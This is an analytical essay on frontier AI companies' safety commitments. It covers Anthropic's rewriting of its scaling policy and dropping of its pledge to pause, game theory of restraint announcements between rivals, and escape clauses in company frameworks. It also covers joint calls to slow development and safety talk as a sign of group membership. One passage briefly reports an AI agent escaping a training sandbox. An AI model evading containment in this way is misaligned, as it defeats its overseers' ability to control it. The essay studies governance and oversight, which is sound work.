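The best-known evidence of what staff told outsiders is an exchange on LessWrong. Someone complained that the policy left unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pledge and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy". Since Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger has maintained that he was only defending the clarity of the conditions and never claimed that Anthropic couldn't change them. That is a fair account of his literal words, but Zvi thinks that on a plain reading he was also attacking people for doubting that the company had bound itself.

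Hubinger seems to have been sincere. He had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and it had fallen to about 0% by April 2026.

Habryka also reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't secure their models against state-backed hackers. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but Thomas partly backs him up. He considers the Hubinger exchange a bad example, but accepts that Anthropic and many of its employees presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. An employee has little to gain from admitting that, so it should count for a lot. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic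 responsible for the impression, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky always described the policy to him as something weaker.

The evidence of reliance is thinner. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, accuses Anthropic of using the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas replies that the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though a smaller one than earlier talk of Anthropic not pushing forward the frontier of AI. He also says the company wanted such commitments to become law and thought that trying them out would help. Karnofsky is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what, and who made important plans because of it. His complaint is reasonable, since most critics say "people" relied on the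 pledge without naming them. But it's hard to believe that nobody relied on it, because reassuring such people was one of the policy's purposes.

Anthropic staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it the next month. When Anthropic published version 2.2 that May, outsiders read about a "public commitment" that people inside the company were already discussing how to replace. This weakens a defence Anthropic could offer, that anyone who relied on the pledge should have noticed that the company could amend it. Many proposals never become policy, and Zvi confirmed that the board approved this one only shortly before its release, but a candidate weighing a job offer in 2025 would still have wanted to know that it was under discussion.

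Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the rewrite was "any kind of U-turn". He argued that it made no sense to commit to stopping alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". That is a reason to withdraw the pledge, but it doesn't show that Anthropic kept it. Karnofsky describes the move away from unilateral pausing as the biggest change in version 3.0.

The charge is therefore largely right, because Anthropic broke a promise, judged by what it had led people to expect. But there is no clear case of it training or releasing a model in breach of the pledge while the pledge was in force. It withdrew the pledge openly and in advance, through its own procedure, which Zvi credits as more honest than quietly breaking it later.

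Habryka thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, because it was unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims, but that the company should still be held to account for abandoning it. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because a company without the pledge is more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they moved some way towards the company's view.

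They compare three options Anthropic had: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, which Anthropic chose, because using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much its own models added to the risk. But they worry that rivals will copy the retreat and not the new reports, and they think Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

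### The case for a policy the company can revise

Karnofsky's defence starts from the policy's purpose. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says he wanted such policies to push companies into building safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to spread a common understanding of the risks. A voluntary pause by one company was, in his account, never a main goal. None of the three aims he lists requires an unbreakable promise. A company will work hard to avoid publicly missing a standard it has itself linked to safety.

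Karnofsky's main evidence is the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse. To make its models hard to jailbreak for weapons purposes, Anthropic had to build filters into its live products and keep them cheap enough to run. It also had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get partners that sell its models to run the same filters. Dozens of people with other priorities had to cooperate. He believes that without something like the RSP, only some teams would have made the effort, and the protection would have been weak. After the company published a report on the safeguards, staff also began to object to proposed changes because they would have to explain them in the next report.

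This is an insider's judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and he has a stake in the answer. It is more believable because he volunteers the failures. He isn't sure the protection against jailbreaks was worth the effort, and he thinks the focus on preventing model theft may have drawn attention away from ordinary security. The pressure also left gaps, since nobody noticed for eleven months that the filters were off on the platforms contractors used.

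For the next level, however, Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds within about two years, and that he knew of no way to meet the matching security standards in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope. He concludes that a target motivates people only if it is ambitious but achievable, and the Roadmap is based on that idea.

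Karnofsky also argues that rigid thresholds made Anthropic's risk assessments less reliable. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold meant halting development, everyone involved had a strong reason to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure. When a company judges its own models, a promise with a harsher penalty can make its factual claims less informative. Suppose Anthropic would report "not crossed" for 95% of models below a threshold. If the penalty for crossing it were so severe that Anthropic would also report this for 60% of models above it, a reader who started at even odds and saw that report should be only 61% confident that the model is below the threshold. If a milder penalty cut that 60% to 20%, the reader could be 83% confident.

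Later events fit this argument. While the old policy was in force, Anthropic strained to rule out that its models had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. In November 2026, it stated in its share prospectus that they had met the new threshold for automated research, which no longer triggered an automatic pause. But its models had also become much more capable by then, so the change of rules may not explain the difference.

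Critics have replied to each part of this defence. Zvi doubts that missing an aspirational goal would look bad enough to change what a company does. Karnofsky complains that people treated the policy as sacred, but Zvi thinks their anger was what enforced it. In his view, a company that cites this anger as a reason to drop its commitments is removing the only thing that deterred it from breaking them. Karnofsky also thinks governments find it easier to require what companies already do, but Zvi notes that this seems to be a reason for companies to commit to more.

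Chris Painter of METR also worried that without a threshold, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Others objected that a commitment to pause is partly meant to discourage rivals from racing, so it can be worth keeping even when pausing no longer looks attractive.

Karnofsky's ASL-3 example also can't show that a goal works without the threat of a pause, because Anthropic built those safeguards while that threat was still in its policy. He answers that most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the goal was public and that leadership backed it. He expects the prospect of embarrassment and poor performance reviews to keep motivating people, though he concedes that this is a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training new models. Anthropic met its jailbreak-finding goal early with no pause at stake, which gives his view some support. But that is only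 one goal, and Anthropic chose it because it seemed achievable and graded its own performance.

Another possible remedy for distorted risk assessments is to keep the consequence but let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. A company that expected an unfavorable ruling could still amend the policy first, but it would have to do so publicly, and its reason would be obvious.

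### How to read "we commit"

After Anthropic rewrote its policy, Thomas wrote that the company was now "committed" to reporting on some of its internal models. Habryka objected that the company had just rejected most of what people mean by the word and should say that it intends to report on them. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy", but Zvi sided with Habryka. Thomas's phrase is accurate if readers remember that the policy can change, but most won't, so "intends" is the safer word for anything that would be difficult to carry out.

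Some of the text still deserves a stronger label. Anthropic would save little by abandoning its Risk Reports, and readers would notice if one failed to appear, so its promise to publish them is probably reliable. Keeping its promise to delay development if it has a clear lead could cost billions of dollars, and Anthropic decides whether the lead exists. A reader can better judge a commitment by asking how much the company would lose by keeping it and whether outsiders would know when it applied. The wording matters much less, since "we commit to pause" was about as strong as English allows.

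A company may also do more than it has promised. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In April Zvi had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. By early December the pause was only a few days old, too short to show whether he was wrong. Even a long pause would mainly be evidence about the judgement of Anthropic's current leaders, because the text of the policy did not require it.

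Amodei's essay also contains a sentence that sounds like the old pledge. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says he believes AI can be built safely, adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This has the form of a conditional commitment, but the condition is a change of mind among the people who run Anthropic, and nobody else could tell it had happened unless they said so.

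## Safety policies as signals to rival companies

A company can change what its rivals do by announcing a policy that it remains free to drop. If OpenAI expects Anthropic to hold a model back for safety testing, OpenAI can take longer over its own tests with less risk of falling behind. An announcement may create that expectation even if Anthropic would face no penalty for dropping the policy.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four outside groups, including METR. Anthropic could not force OpenAI to follow, so this is roughly what one would expect to see if Anthropic's commitment had worked as a coordination signal. But OpenAI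 was also under pressure from critics and may have had other reasons.

### When a rival should believe an announcement

In their paper on cheap talk, Farrell and Rabin give two tests for an announcement about what the speaker will do. It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to do as it said once the listener believed it. It is *self-signaling* if only a speaker who meant it would want the listener to believe it. "I'll keep right," signaled to an oncoming driver on a narrow road, passes both tests. If the other driver believes it, keeping right is the safe thing to do, and a driver who meant to keep left would not want the other driver to believe it.

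In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a game in which an announcement passes only the first test. Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to restrain their development or race, with these payoffs:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 9 each | 0 for the company, 8 for the rival |
| **Company races** | 8 for the company, 0 for the rival | 7 each |

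Both companies do best if both restrain. But a company that restrains alone gets nothing, while racing guarantees it at least 7. If it thinks the rival will restrain with probability p, it can expect

from restraint: 9p

from racing: 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p

Restraint is worth choosing only if 9p is at least 7 + p, which means that p must be at least 7/8.

Suppose the rival announces that it will restrain itself. The announcement is self-committing, because if the company believes it and restrains itself too, the rival gets 9 by keeping its word and only 8 by breaking it. But it isn't self-signaling, because a rival that plans to race also wants the company to restrain itself, since it then gets 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of rival have a reason to make the announcement, so Aumann argued that the company learns nothing from it about which kind it faces.

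Real announcements may be slightly informative, and how much they help depends on how much the companies already trust each other. A company that is 50% confident in its rival's restraint will restrain itself only if a restrained rival is at least seven times as likely to make the announcement as a racing one. If every restrained rival would make it and 80% of racing ones would too, the company's confidence rises only to 56%. A company that is already 80% confident needs a ratio of only 1.75, so the announcement can persuade it to restrain itself even if more than half of racing rivals would make it too.

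Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would help a lot in practice. In experiments that Gary Charness published in 2000, players usually reached the better outcome if they sent their messages before choosing what to do, but did much worse if they chose first. This may be because a message sent after the decision can only be an attempt to influence the other player. By the same reasoning, a company's call for restraint should be less credible if its next big training run has already started.

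### Which game AI companies are in

If racing alone yields 10 instead of 8, racing is always the better choice. A company that expects its rival to restrain itself gets 10 by racing and 9 by restraining itself, and one that expects its rival to race gets 7 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI race as one. An announcement of restraint now fails both tests, and a company would race even if it fully believed its rival's announcement.

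Companies can sometimes escape the dilemma if they play repeatedly and can see each other's choices. Racing gains a company 1 today, but if its rival responds by racing from then on, the company loses 2 in every later round. Restraint is the better choice as long as the company gives each round at least a third of the weight of the one before. However, AI companies can't easily see each other's training runs, and a company that expects the winner to gain a permanent lead may not care about later rounds. A fine of 2 for racing alone would also work, because it turns the dilemma back into Aumann's game, in which assurances can at least help.

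Karnofsky argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that the race isn't a coordination problem, because too many of the people in it want to race. In the game's terms, they prefer everyone racing to everyone holding back, perhaps because they think the danger is small or the benefits urgent. Reassuring them that their rivals would hold back would then do little to stop them.

Companies' public statements fit the prisoner's dilemma better. In October, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the company could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to coordinate (Huxiu, *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势*, 2026, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information). A month earlier, he had said publicly that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work on slowing down (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). The two statements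 are compatible if OpenAI meant to take only steps that would not weaken its competitive position much. One such step was to write a safety case, an explicit argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run it expected to greatly increase capability.

Companies have also paused briefly on their own. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company has its own reasons to stop after an accident, so rivals can learn less from this pause about how OpenAI would respond to a danger that had not yet caused one.

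Anthropic has come closest to saying how much restraint it would accept if its rivals were bound too. In November it adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a frontier model, during which it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. As Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every frontier company. A company that preferred joint restraint but feared restraining itself alone would offer something like this. But a company could also propose the longer wait because it didn't expect the law to pass.

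In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days is nearly worthless because the wait is so short. Amodei called the offer a first small step, and The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the wait could grow over time. Even if Häggström is right about the safety benefit, rivals learn from the offer roughly how much delay Anthropic will accept on its own.

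The answer therefore probably depends on how much restraint is at stake. Companies have accepted delays of days or weeks without waiting for rivals, so restraint that brief can't be ruinous for a company acting alone. A company that paused for a year could lose its place at the frontier, and the prisoner's dilemma seems to describe that choice better. Karnofsky's account may be right about some companies and wrong about others, which makes matters worse, since a single company determined to race can undermine everyone else's restraint.

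Aumann's game has only two players, and trust is harder with more. Suppose a company has five rivals, any one of which could make its restraint useless by racing, and it is 95% confident that each will show restraint. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five do is only 77%, below the 87.5% (7/8) it needs. It would have to be more than 97% confident in each one. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that Altman raised this problem with OpenAI's staff in September, when he said the company might coordinate a pause with others but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree.

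### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each include escape clauses or similar provisions in their safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do. The companies differ in their starting positions and in how much freedom they give themselves.

| Framework | What depends on rivals | Limits on the company |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (April 2025) | It may lower its safeguards in an area if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable protections. | It must confirm the facts rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. |
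| **Google DeepMind** (September 2025) | It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and may adopt them only if others do. | It names no triggering event and sets no special procedure for using this freedom. |
| **Anthropic** (July 2026) | It will strengthen its safeguards or delay if its rivals have strong protections, or delay if it has a clear lead. | It keeps its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. |

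Clauses that make a company's safeguards conditional on its rivals' safeguards can support cooperation. A company that promises strong safeguards as long as its rivals have them gives those rivals a reason to keep theirs. The promise is also easier to believe than an unconditional one, because keeping it never leaves the company with the worst outcome, in which it is the only careful one.

But a promise to match rivals' safeguards can also leave every company waiting for the others to improve. Suppose two companies will each use strong safeguards if and only if the other does. Neither has a reason to change first, whether they both start with strong safeguards or weak ones. If they start with weak ones, both can truthfully say that they are keeping their promise. The outcome depends on where they start, so it matters that Anthropic moved in February from a high baseline that it might lower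 to a lower one that it might raise.

OpenAI's clause is the better design in this respect because it starts with the stronger safeguards and requires evidence before lowering them. If two companies each had to stay more protective than the other, neither could use the clause to undercut its rival. The rule is much less demanding when the rival has almost no safeguards, since OpenAI could then remain more protective with only weak ones. Almost the only remaining constraint would be OpenAI's own judgment of whether overall risk would rise.

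A single developer without comparable safeguards could allow OpenAI to lower its own, and a single rival that cannot make a strong case for its safety could release Anthropic from its promise to match the others or delay. Another Anthropic clause, which GovAI considers a valuable addition, allows one careful rival to raise the company's standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost.

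Whether this happens depends on what the companies can see of each other. A rival might be able to test the filters on a public model, but it can't readily inspect another company's defenses against theft, and publishing the details would help thieves. If strong evidence is hard to get, a clause that requires it will rarely take effect, and each company will keep its original position. Companies that want others to match their security would have to let someone check it and report the result.

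### How safety frameworks spread

METR introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before the AI summit in Seoul.

The sixteen companies that made the Seoul pledge had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety policies. Four more companies later joined the pledge. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published in the weeks around the Paris summit. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eight of the twenty companies still had not published one by December 2025.

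The timing suggests that government pressure did more than Anthropic's example to get the later companies to publish. Anthropic's policy had been public for almost a year and a half by the Paris meeting, yet most of its competitors waited until a deadline approached. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more likely to have imitated Anthropic, since they published before the Seoul pledge. But Anthropic's influence on them is hard to separate from METR's and from that of governments, which had already begun to take an interest in such policies.

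Imitation probably explains more about the frameworks' contents. They share an outline, partly because of the Seoul pledge, which itself borrowed from the early policies. Shared wording is stronger evidence of imitation. OpenAI's first framework reserved its highest biological risk level for a model that could help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft's framework, published over a year later, uses the phrase "highly dangerous novel threat" to describe its critical level. But Microsoft is also OpenAI's partner, so the two may have shared the text rather than Microsoft copying it from a competitor.

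The least demanding parts of safety frameworks are the most widely adopted. All twelve published frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and only seven commit to tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities. Cohere's framework, one of the twelve, has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting anything. A rival that knew only that Cohere had adopted a framework would learn almost nothing about whether Cohere would ever slow down.

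The frameworks may have influenced rivals most through legislators. GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess capability thresholds. The European code of practice asks for risk tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic could not have forced competitors to adopt these ideas, but its policy gave legislators a working example.

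A voluntary framework can change what the law requires of every company, even if the company that wrote it later abandons it. This weakens the usual complaint that such frameworks are useless if companies can amend them. But legislators who treat current practice as a guide to what is feasible may also require less after companies have weakened their frameworks.

### Joint calls to slow down

During 2026, AI companies and their employees increasingly called for everyone to show restraint at the same time. In July, more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. In September, Altman called for a US–China agreement on AI (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). In November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI,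 Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities.

| Statement | What it proposes | What its signers or authors take on |
|---|---|---|
| ***Pacing the Frontier*** (July) | US support for technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible. | Nothing. |
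| **Altman's treaty call** (September) | US–China rules on development, testing and monitoring, with oversight by both countries or an international body. | Nothing unless the governments agree. |
| **Paris Call** (November) | Outside testing of models and shared alerts about serious incidents. | Both of these, but testing only "where appropriate". There are no deadlines or common risk limits. |
| **OpenAI's proposal** (November) | Limits on capability that loosen over time, with proof of adequate safeguards before passing each one. | A pledge never to build superintelligence rather than lose human control. It sets no first limit and no penalty. |

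*Pacing the Frontier* began with 1,171 signatories and had more than 1,300 by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

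A private survey could reveal that people at every company are worried, but a public list of their names also lets each of them see that the others know it. This shared knowledge matters in Aumann's game, because a company that is willing to hold back may still race if it thinks its rival doesn't trust it. The list can do much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company has a reason to race even if it trusts its rival completely.

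Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of slowing later and did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Employees can't commit their companies, though Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. Schulman wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, but the statement doesn't include that request.

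A request for a rule that binds everyone provides different evidence from a promise of restraint. In both Aumann's game and the prisoner's dilemma, a company gets 9 if both restrain and 7 if both race, so even a company that would race without a binding rule has good reason to want one. A sincere request is evidence that the company is not one of Karnofsky's willing racers, but not that it will restrain itself without the rule.

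A company also risks less by making a request that nobody expects to succeed. Altman told Fortune that the two governments could set out a treaty in a one-page document, but experts thought Trump and Xi were unlikely to agree to a slowdown at their meeting that month (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). A company that secretly wanted to race could therefore have backed the treaty at little risk. Its lobbying on a bill with a real chance of passing would be better evidence of its intentions.

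Foreign rivals have another reason for doubt, because the leading companies would gain if those behind them slowed down, whether or not the leaders did too. China called the appeals for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The accusation may be unfair to many of the signers, but it fits Aumann's game, in which even a company that plans to race wants its rival to show restraint. Chinese developers would have more reason to believe an American company that let them verify its own slowdown.

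Companies took on some obligations in the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it. A signer could keep its word and still face several powerful developers that had made no such promises. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets each company decide when to admit testers. The shared alerts are probably more useful, because rivals can learn from an accident even if nobody agrees to slow down.

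OpenAI's proposal comes closer to an agreement that could change companies' incentives. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. A common measure would help companies tell whether their rivals are holding back or racing. But perplexity does not directly measure how well a model hacks or hides its actions, so models with similar scores could pose rather different levels of danger. OpenAI also did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

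OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been working on a standards body that could supply some of these missing pieces. Huxiu reported in October that they expected to launch it around the turn of the year, but disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei sees as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, could begin this work sooner. But each company currently negotiates its own terms with them, so a rival can't assume that clean reports from different companies mean the same thing.

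## Safety language as a sign of group membership

Politicians, investors and researchers choosing an employer all listen to how a company talks about safety, partly to work out whose side it is on. Some safety statements mainly serve to show which group the speaker belongs to, though they can also be true and sincere. An outsider can distinguish these statements from beliefs that a group happens to share by finding a time when the group changed its mind but the evidence stayed the same, and checking whether the speaker's position changed too.

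A group's opinion can also be evidence. If most safety researchers became less worried about AI-designed weapons, a company that trusted their expertise would have good reason to worry less too. The company's change looks more like conformity if the company can't explain why the researchers changed their minds, or if it expresses the new view only to them.

### Why a company would want to belong

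A company that uses the vocabulary of people who worry about AI risk may find it easier to hire and keep them. This vocabulary may also help it gain acceptance among safety researchers elsewhere, who advise governments and whose disapproval can make a job at the company embarrassing. But some investors and politicians distrust "doomers", a dismissive name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and may prefer a company that talks about growth and opportunity.

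A company can try to please both audiences. When OpenAI published policy proposals for superintelligence in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called them "a real improvement" on the company's earlier documents, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need* (2026). But Calvin also pointed to OpenAI executives' role in Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. Wanting audits is consistent with opposing most AI bills, but someone who had read only the proposals might have misjudged what OpenAI's leaders would support.

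Groups have reason to make membership demanding. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1992 that strict churches benefit from odd rules about dress or diet because they put off people who want to belong without contributing. In 2003 Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested a related idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Communes that demanded more sacrifices tended to last longer, but only if they were religious. The AI safety community is mostly secular, so the theory may not apply to it. If it does, safety researchers should give a company little credit for its vocabulary, which anyone can learn, and more for steps that lose it customers or political allies.

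People can also sincerely adopt their group's beliefs. Dan Kahan, who studies how people judge risks, points out that one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends over the wrong opinion. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 American adults, Kahan and colleagues found that the disagreement between cultural groups about climate risk was largest among people with the highest scientific literacy and numeracy. So technical skill may not stop an engineer from absorbing colleagues' views about AI. Kahan's argument applies less well to a chief executive, whose opinion of the danger can determine whether a model goes on sale.

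### How three companies write about safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *What is Safety?*. They searched each company's website for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", discarded irrelevant pages, and used 25 results from each. The collection, finished by July 2025, contained 38 updates on matters such as policy changes, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research documents. They used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how language creates and justifies power. Two of the researchers developed a list of themes and refined it on sample documents, and one of them then applied it to the whole collection.

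The companies described safety as a duty they share with users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who would be responsible for harm. They supported regulation while trying to limit it. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The companies also presented safety as a process that never ends, which De and colleagues think leaves room to excuse failures. Anthropic compared its testing to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft, but regulators in those industries can stop unsafe operations.

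De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and do not generalise, and that public documents may not reflect what happens inside a company. They studied authority rather than group membership. Three companies might write alike because they belong to the same community, or because they face the same lawsuits or believe the same things. Testing for a group marker requires tracking how the wording changes over time, which they did not do.

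### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in AI according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

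The sentence would have worked well as a group marker. It committed its signatories to nothing, and it separated them from others in the field, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who did not sign and publicly dismissed the danger. It was a strange thing for a company head to tell customers, but saying it was less risky when the heads of rival companies were saying it too. Hinton had just left Google and Bengio was a university professor, so neither was promoting an employer's product. Their signatures show that people could believe the sentence without a commercial reason, but they don't show that the company heads believed it.

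Altman's other statements are a partial test of whether he fits his safety language to his audience. In 2015, before co-founding OpenAI, he described superhuman AI as probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* contrasts this with his later appeals for calm, which came as AI was advancing faster. If he softened his language while the evidence of danger grew, that would suggest he was following his audience. But a call for calm is about how the public should react, and he could make it while thinking the danger was as great as ever.

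A reader commented on the AI Futures Project blog that Altman recently reaffirmed the extinction risk when an interviewer asked about it directly, although he no longer brings it up himself. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that people's answers to direct questions are probably a better guide to their beliefs than the subjects they choose to raise, which reveal more about whom they want to please.

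### A social license to work at Anthropic

Habryka, who accuses Anthropic of breaking its pledge to pause, also thinks the pledge helped its employees socially. In a comment that Zvi quotes, he wrote that senior staff "benefitted hugely" from "getting social license to work at Anthropic", meaning other people's tolerance for work they might otherwise condemn. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may well want a friend who builds it to justify doing so.

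Ruben Bloom, another critic quoted in the same post, recalls Anthropic employees giving two such justifications. In 2022 they told Bloom that the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI. After Anthropic abandoned that idea, employees cited its Responsible Scaling Policy instead, and still concluded that it was fine to work there. This is what one would expect if the reasons were mainly for display, but people also usually have several reasons for taking a job and tend to mention the one most likely to persuade the listener.

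People worried about AI may also have accepted Anthropic's staff because they believed what the company's policy promised. Zvi explains that many of them saw such policies as a compromise, in which a company could carry on for now because it would stop if it failed to meet its own conditions. If that is why they accepted the staff, the policy was working as a commitment.

Habryka's claim implies that Anthropic's employees should have lost some standing after the company withdrew the pledge in February 2026. The safety community did become more critical of Anthropic that year, but it had other grievances too. A better test would be whether safety researchers became more likely to turn down job offers from Anthropic after February, relative to offers from its rivals. The companies presumably have these figures but haven't published them.

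### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

"Handoverism" is the view that humanity should eventually entrust its future to a superintelligent AI. After three weeks living in San Francisco, Teslo found it alarmingly common among people who care about AI risk (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had attacked a similar view in a lecture at Harvard in October. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus"* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that he called it a "silent consensus" that exists because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. OpenAI put a version of the lecture on its website on 18 November, with a note that the views were Ball's own.

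A week later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that the idea of handing some decisions to superintelligent AI was popular inside Anthropic and that rival executives were objecting to it. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

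Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but had mixed views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The leaders therefore seem to have agreed that AI should not be handed governance, even as they argued in public about which of them held that view.

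Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", and of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). In effect, he was calling their statements signs of group membership. One test is whether the companies are building different things, as they should be if OpenAI means something by human control that Anthropic doesn't.

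OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans look similar so far. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". But The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI also thinks AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Anthropic said Claude was already writing more than 90% of its code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

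In OpenAI's favor, it was using this language before the quarrel, writing in *Built for broad benefit* that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". Its 30 November proposal for shared limits on capability was also more than a slogan. Constantin reports that Pachocki had published OpenAI's own scores on the proposed measure the week before.

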